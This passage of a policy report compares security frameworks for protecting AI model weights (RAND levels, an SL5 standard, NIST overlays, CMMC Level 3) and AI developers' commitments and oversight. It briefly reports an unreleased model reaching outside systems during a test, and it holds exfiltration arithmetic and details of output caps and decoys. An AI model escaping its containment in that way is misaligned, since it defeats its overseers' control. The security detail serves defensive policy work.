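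Thiergart and colleagues released the first version in March 2026 and updated it in June. It has 43 controls in 10 families and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches RAND's five years. Under the draft:

- Weights stay in special enclaves, and a physical limit on bandwidth at each enclave's boundary is supposed to prevent theft even if every other measure fails.
- Transfers between enclaves that are too large for the limit travel on encrypted physical media.
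- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* presents his national program as a way to keep the option of SL5 open in case it "becomes strategically important". This is easier to defend than claiming that every developer needs SL5 now, because some of the buildings and hardware take years to prepare.

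RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to the knowledge behind the models. It identifies 44 ways to steal that knowledge and proposes five matching levels. A cap on traffic would do little to prevent this theft, because a researcher can explain a training method in a brief conversation.

NIST has moved more slowly. It planned to publish the first draft of its AI overlays for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. As of early December, it seems to have released only a concept paper and an outline for one use, predictive AI. The renamed project's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still lists controls for AI developers as a proposed use.

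The outline is for organizations that have already implemented NIST's moderate set of controls, and Pillitteri and Vassilev's project asked readers whether that was the right starting point. NIST intends the moderate set for systems whose compromise would cause serious harm, and its high set for those where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. The moderate set may suit a company that uses predictive AI, but it seems a weak starting point for one that stores the weights of a model that could help design a weapon.

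| Work | Who wrote it | Status | Built on NIST's SP 800-53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Thiergart and five others | First version, voluntary | Yes |
| AI overlays | NIST | Concept paper and one outline, voluntary | Yes |
| Defense Department framework for AI security | The department, on orders from Congress | Required by the December 2025 defense law | Must draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible |
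| Levels for algorithmic insights | RAND | Research report | Adapts RAND's own scale |
| National sprint to SL5 | Nevo | Policy proposal | Starts from RAND's scale |

### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic uses its own levels, called AI Safety Levels. It activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The protections included early limits on outgoing traffic, which slow the theft of weights because the files are so large, as in the 18.5-day example.

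Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was not meant to stop states. The 2025 edition of its policy tests whether the weights are "highly protected against non-state attackers". In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a state from the attackers the standard covers. It argued that the main danger from these models came from large numbers of people using them without safeguards, and that jailbreaks were more likely than theft to make this possible. That is reasonable for amateurs trying to make a weapon, but it does not address what a state could do with a stolen model.

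The newest confirmed edition, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because a careful developer that paused would leave the lead to less careful ones.

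It would delay its own work to meet the recommendations if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would also delay to match competitors if all of them had strong safety measures.

The recommendation for automated research is a little odd. Anthropic wants developers to show that even groups backed by "top-tier states" would gain little from theft, but RAND's definitions call for SL5 against a top-priority operation by such a state. Anthropic says developers need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety agreement, so SL4 might be enough if the strongest states had joined one.

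Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), last updated on 19 October, sets a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The list now includes the physical security of data centers. Anthropic thinks models able to automate top-tier research could plausibly arrive in early 2027, which might be before those improvements are in place.

Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows how hard the higher levels are to reach. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic was skeptical in May that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that these networks would also need.

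### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

OpenAI doesn't seem to commit to a RAND level or to stopping a particular class of attacker. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the EU, describes encrypting unreleased weights, keeping detailed logs, and requiring more than one person to approve access. OpenAI aligns its security program with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and auditors examine its controls for a SOC 2 report, which covers whether they worked over a period of time. Many ordinary software companies do the same, and neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 was designed to measure resistance to a state.

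OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties protection to a model's capabilities. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This matters for weights because a model can be dangerous to steal long before its release. OpenAI's highest level for cyber offense is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A thief could use such a model against other companies.

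In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI seems not to have published a finished replacement. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it now trains its frontier models on systems with no live internet access to keep the models contained. The same barrier would also make it harder for a thief to send the weights out.

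Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it may have since revised, recommended protection roughly at SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treated these as recommendations for the industry, and its own adoption could depend on what other developers did.

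### Who checks

The developers mostly decide for themselves whether their protection is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge it. Reviewers need expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, but not in defending networks. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.

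At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that company leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company also pays for independent security assessments. For its most capable model in August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations on testing the model's capabilities, not its security against theft. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

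Outside attackers may still test these companies' defenses. Anthropic (2026) described plans in 2024 to hire red teams that would imitate insiders and compromised suppliers, and to plant decoy model weights. These plans were not binding, and there seem to be no public results on how far a red team got. The companies have good reason to keep such results secret, but without them an outsider can't tell whether a developer that claims strong protection is closer to SL2 or SL4.

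Anthropic thinks voluntary promises are not enough. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A developer with weak protection could then no longer undercut one that had paid for SL4.

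## How Level 3 compares with the proposed levels for model weights

Outsiders who judge a developer's security need to agree on what to check. RAND's levels describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but nobody has turned all the levels into requirements that an assessor could mark "met" or "not met". CMMC Level 3 has such requirements and assessors trained to apply them, although the Defense Department wrote it to protect files like missile drawings.

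### The mapping that RAND published

Nevo and colleagues linked their proposed security levels to CMMC in 2024. For SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and dishonest insiders, they list the measures in SP 800-171 and, once the Defense Department finalized them, those in CMMC Level 3. For SL4, which covers the routine operations of leading states, they list controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard baseline for cloud services. For SL5, they call for the protection the government requires for top secret intelligence.

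This puts Level 3 lower than its own documents suggest. The department aims Level 3 at APTs, while Nevo and colleagues expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". If they are right, a certified contractor is fairly well protected against criminal gangs but much less so against APTs.

A developer at SL3 would have adopted Level 3's measures along with many others, so a Level 3 certificate doesn't show that a company has reached SL3. Nevo and colleagues wrote before the department had finalized its list of 24 requirements. They borrowed the measures but not the assessment, so a developer could follow their advice without a CMMC certificate, a FedRAMP certification or government accreditation of its secure rooms.

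Thiergart and colleagues plan a detailed mapping for the SL5 standard, starting from FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's cloud requirements for classified information. This starting point is well above Level 3, which lets contractors keep CUI in a cloud service that meets only FedRAMP Moderate. No one seems to have published a requirement-by-requirement comparison of Level 3 with RAND's levels.

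### Ten kinds of defense

Each RAND level includes everything in the levels below it, so the last three columns list only what each level adds. The third column covers the requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 that the department left out.

| Defense | Level 3 | Rest of SP 800-172 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Physical or logical, as the contractor chooses | Moving functions around so that attackers can't find them | Weights in a few central places, on machines with no less secure uses | Physically separate setups, with simple dedicated hardware at every connection | A completely isolated network, or special devices that never release the weights |
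| Outgoing data | Secure transfer between areas, with no limit on volume | Deleting old CUI | Interfaces that make copying hard, for example by capping output | Hardware caps on all continuous output, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 GB a month out of the isolated network, after review by several people |
| Device and software integrity | Signature or root-of-trust checks, detection of wrong settings, an inventory, blocking of unknown devices | Scheduled rebuilding, checks that critical components work correctly | Frequent comparison with a clean master copy, critical updates on staff devices within two days | Approved programs only, audits of the code inside hardware | Mathematical proof that key hardware works correctly |
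| Hardware-protected computing | **No requirement** | No requirement | No requirement | Confidential computing, when available | Tamperproof devices that run the model but can't output its weights |
| Personnel | Training, response to adverse information | Enhanced screening, approval by two people | Background checks for everyone, extensive screening every six months for people with access | A reliability program like the one for staff who handle nuclear weapons | Nobody works on the system alone, and key people get personal protection |
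| Hunting and monitoring | Round-the-clock monitoring, irregular hunts, a response team | Continual monitoring for suspicious behavior | Frequent checks for intruders, staff review of samples of sensitive activity | An alert for anything outside a short list of known behavior | Nothing further |
| Deception | **No requirement** | Misleading attackers, unpredictable routines | Decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights | Better decoys, and monitoring that most staff can't see | Nothing further |
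| Physical security | **No requirement** beyond the basic ones | No requirement | Two locked doors or checkpoints, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | No phones or laptops near the weights, more guards | Several armed guards at all times, frequent inspection of every device |
| Supply chain | Monitoring of risks, a plan updated each year | Components of different kinds | Suppliers with access must be as secure as the developer | Evidence of how each piece of software was built | Products made in-house or from extremely reliable sources |
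| Testing by outside attackers | A yearly test, which the contractor's own staff may run | No requirement | An elite outside team with the system's code and employee passwords | A team experienced with foreign intelligence services, and constant attempts to get weights out | A team searching for unknown flaws |

The gap on deception may close. According to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final*, a vendor's guide to the new edition, Revision 3 has a requirement titled "Decoys", which calls for fake systems that detect and divert attackers. Nevo and colleagues included decoys at SL3 but reported that many experts think they don't work. The Tularosa experiment is some evidence that they do, at least when an attacker has to explore the network.

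The largest difference is in outgoing data. Level 3 governs how files may move between areas but does not limit their volume, which makes sense for drawings. If SL4's suggested cap were set at 5% of 2 terabytes a year, the prime contractor's firewall would let out about 25 kilobits a second, and a 5-megabyte drawing would get through in 26 minutes. The cap protects weights only because they are so large, so a contractor that copied this part of RAND's scheme would gain very little.

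### A rough placement

A Level 3 contractor probably reaches SL2 in most respects and SL3 in a few. It comes close to SL3 on device and software integrity and on monitoring. On isolation, its level depends on whether the contractor chose dedicated machines or only software rules. Hardware-protected computing doesn't affect the comparison with SL3 because RAND doesn't ask for it until SL4. Level 3 falls short of SL3 in the other six rows.

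Level 3 might even fall short of SL2 on testing, since Nevo and colleagues already expect an accredited outside firm to attack the system at SL2. They also warn that extra investment in one kind of defense doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent threat hunters won't stop someone from walking into an unlocked server room. A strict reader would therefore grade a contractor by its weakest area and might not rate it SL2.

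This placement is only approximate because the two schemes define their levels differently. Level 3 lists practices, and a contractor passes by implementing them, whether or not they would stop a real attacker. RAND defines each level by a type of attacker, then suggests measures that might stop it. Nevo and colleagues say these benchmarks are for calibration and are not a standard, so a company could reach SL3 by other means. It could also adopt every measure and still be breached by a criminal group through a server missing from its inventory.

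*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a Level 3 contractor is not far from adequate protection. If the second group is right, the difference between SL3 and SL5 hardly matters against such an operation. Nobody has publicly tested either opinion.

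Company size also complicates the comparison. SL3 calls for a security team with the capacity of at least 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. The sixty-person firm in the cost calculation could get its monitoring with a quarter of an analyst's time, but under SL3 it would need a security team equal to 40% of its workforce. The prime contractor with 6,000 employees would need 300 security staff, while the calculation gave it 14 for monitoring and hunting. Some of the 300 would do other security jobs, but the gap is still wide.

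### What AI developers could borrow from the defense scheme

Supporters of using CMMC as a template can concede that the 24 Level 3 requirements are too weak to protect model weights. Its procedures are more useful as a template than those requirements.

Someone has to set the values in RAND's measures, as the department did for Level 3. Nevo and colleagues give most of their numbers as examples, and some are inconsistent. At SL3, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as total output stays low, "e.g., less than 1 percent" of the weights' size a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes. They also suggest a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher and a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the suggested total.

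The difference matters because Nevo and colleagues recommend assuming that a thief would store each weight in four bits, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes. Under the quota, one dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to copy it, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. A developer that chose its own number could cite RAND to defend either figure. A regulator could set one limit for everybody and explain how to count the accounts.

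Government assessors are another advantage, since the developer doesn't choose or pay them. They may also be able to use classified intelligence about who is trying to steal weights, which private auditors often can't. But DIBCAC's staff know little about AI data centers, so it would need to hire specialists or give its staff a lot of training.

Voluntary promises cannot as easily replace a legal duty. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the Defense Department's cybersecurity terms without investing enough to meet them. It predicts the same will happen with AI and says that contractors that complied early gained an edge over competitors. An AI developer that exaggerates its security in a published policy may face other legal trouble, but the False Claims Act applies only if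 the developer has billed the government based on a false statement.

### Where the defense scheme fits badly

Level 3 works best when the boundary around the protected files is small. The prime contractor can put its drawings on a few servers and leave most of its staff outside, but a developer can't do the same with weights that thousands of machines and many researchers use.

Suppose a developer trains its models on 10,000 servers in an isolated network. SL5 calls for meticulous inspection of every device, for example weekly, to look for drilled holes, swapped cables and bugs. At ten minutes per server, this takes about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 full-time inspectors. SL5 also forbids working on the system alone, which raises the total to more than 80 inspectors. A large developer could afford that, but a Level 3 rule written for a contractor's server room gives no guidance on how to organize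 it.

The number of researchers is a bigger obstacle. SL3 would let 100 people run their own code on the weights through a capped connection, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts wanted limits in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or impossible. Nevo and colleagues note that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give the user full access to the weights, so those tools would have to change. Level 3 doesn't limit how many people may open CUI, because the department leaves that to the contractor under the basic requirements.

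A large public service would be difficult to run under SL4's output cap. The example cap of 25 kilobits a second allows about 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 people reading answers at 50 tokens a second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need about 63,000 copies of the model, each behind its own cap. Compressing the text would reduce that number but not solve the problem. Nevo and colleagues say that the threshold needs more research, and their experts argued heatedly over whether caps are practical at all. SL5's special devices might avoid the problem because they would never release the weights, but in 2024 nobody was known to have built one.

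The two schemes also rest on different assumptions about a successful break-in. Eleven of Level 3's requirements help the contractor find an intruder and limit the damage. This suits a company with hundreds of drawings, since losing ten is much better than losing them all. With weights, even a partial theft may be a disaster. Nevo and colleagues point out that many models consist of several specialized parts, so a thief with a quarter of the weights might still get dangerous capabilities.

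The threat hunting that Level 3 requires would be much more useful to an AI developer that had first adopted RAND's limits on outgoing data, because those limits give hunters time to notice a theft.

Finally, defense rules change slowly, and Level 3 still relies on NIST's 2021 catalogue. Taft notes that the program has paused several times since 2019, and that each pause led to changes in the standard. By contrast, Nevo and colleagues expected their advice on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly. In 2024, confidential computing on AI chips wasn't ready for everyday use and didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. A regulation written that year could have required technology that wasn't ready, or left it out and needed an amendment as soon as it was.

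A government could put the general duty in a regulation and the technical list in a document that it updates every year. Developers would be less certain about what they must build, and they might complain that officials were changing the law without a proper process. This faster method still seems better because weights lose their value quickly.

### Section 1513 and the suspension

CMMC as it stands may not protect model weights. The program rule in the eCFR covers contractors' systems that handle federal contract information or CUI, and weights that a company trained with its own money for commercial customers would normally be neither. A developer could hold a Level 3 certificate for an enclave containing a few Army documents and keep its most capable model outside the boundary that DIBCAC assesses. Weights that a company trained for the department, or on CUI, might be covered.

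Section 1513 of the December 2025 defense law, which covers AI security, could close this gap. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must build its AI security framework into both its procurement rules and CMMC. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, whether or not they hold CUI.

The law puts its duties on the department first, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Developers have nothing to comply with until the framework reaches their contracts. According to AGORA's summary, the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements. The department's leaders have already decided that CMMC costs too much for many firms, so they might use this cost-benefit test to keep the requirements light, although a large AI developer can pay much more than a machine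 shop.

The SL5 standard is meant to draw on CNSSI 1253, the government's rules for choosing controls for national security systems. Section 1513 also uses those rules as its benchmark for the most capable AI. If both projects go ahead, their lists of controls could be similar, and a developer might be able to satisfy the department's framework and much of the SL5 standard with the same work. There is no sign yet that the two groups are coordinating.

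CMMC exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard chatbot subscription might qualify. If the department added the AI framework to CMMC without changing that exemption, the requirements could cover the weights of a custom military model but not those of the commercial model the developer built it from, even though the two sets of weights might be almost identical.

The July 2026 suspension made section 1513 harder to carry out but did not repeal it, since a department memo can't cancel a law. If the department added its AI framework to CMMC during the suspension, developers would assess their own compliance. The department doesn't seem to have published the framework or said how the suspension affects it.

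According to the suspension memos, as quoted in National Law Review, program managers may still "require additional cybersecurity protections as commensurate with law and regulation". An office buying a powerful model could therefore require limits on outgoing data or an outside red team in that contract. Terms would then vary between offices, an inconsistency CMMC was supposed to end, but this would be better than no protection while the department works on the framework.

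Section 1512 of the same law requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. Section 1533 concerns how the department tests and assesses AI models, and Apollo Research welcomed it in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) as close to one of its own priorities. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the resulting assessment framework is due by June 2027 and must include security requirements along with standards for performance, testing and ethical use.

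Lawfare, a legal commentary site, doubts that the department will emphasize safety in that framework as much as the law's text suggests, because its leaders want to move fast on AI. It sees more agreement between Congress and the department on cybersecurity. The two frameworks could still overlap, and a developer might have to prove the same thing twice.

### Who checks developers' security today

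No government body seems to have the regular job of checking how well AI developers protect their weights, and no leading developer seems to have published an outside assessment against RAND's levels. The checks that do exist differ in who controls them and in what they can show about theft:

| Check | Who controls it | Method | What it shows about theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit | The developer hires the auditor | Reviews policies and samples of evidence | Whether the company runs the controls it describes |
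| Outside review of a developer's safety policy | The developer | Checks whether the company followed its main procedures | Little about whether the defenses work |
| Hired red team | The developer | Attacks within agreed limits | The most direct evidence, but the results usually stay secret |
| CMMC Level 3 assessment, now suspended | DIBCAC | Examines, interviews and tests | Nothing, unless the weights are inside the boundary |

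A government assessor could check the protection of weights better than DIBCAC can check the protection of drawings, because some of RAND's measures produce results that an outsider can verify. At SL4, a developer runs software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. A separate team tries the same by hand, starting from the server that holds the weights. At SL3, the developer has two independent layers of security, and reviewers test each one as if the other had already failed. The system passes only if both layers pass.

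An assessor could plant such a program, wait a month and see whether it found a way out. This would take little of the developer's time and wouldn't depend on how well its staff answer questions. If the program found no way out, the assessor would learn only that the routes it tried were closed. The test also couldn't imitate a bribed engineer or a chip altered before delivery.

The higher levels would be harder to assess because parts of RAND's text are too imprecise to grade pass or fail. For example, Nevo and colleagues want the special SL5 devices to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that federal standard for encryption hardware has only four levels. The SL5 standard is more exact in places. Its *Security Architecture* chapter requires encryption devices between sites to meet at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3, which an assessor can look up, and requires each weight enclave to stay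 within a single facility.

The same chapter applies different rules for secure government rooms depending on whether the developer is concerned only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and other threats. Two developers could therefore both claim SL5 with buildings that meet different rules. An assessor would first have to ask which threats each developer had chosen to defend against, much as DIBCAC has to ask a Level 3 contractor which kind of isolation it picked.
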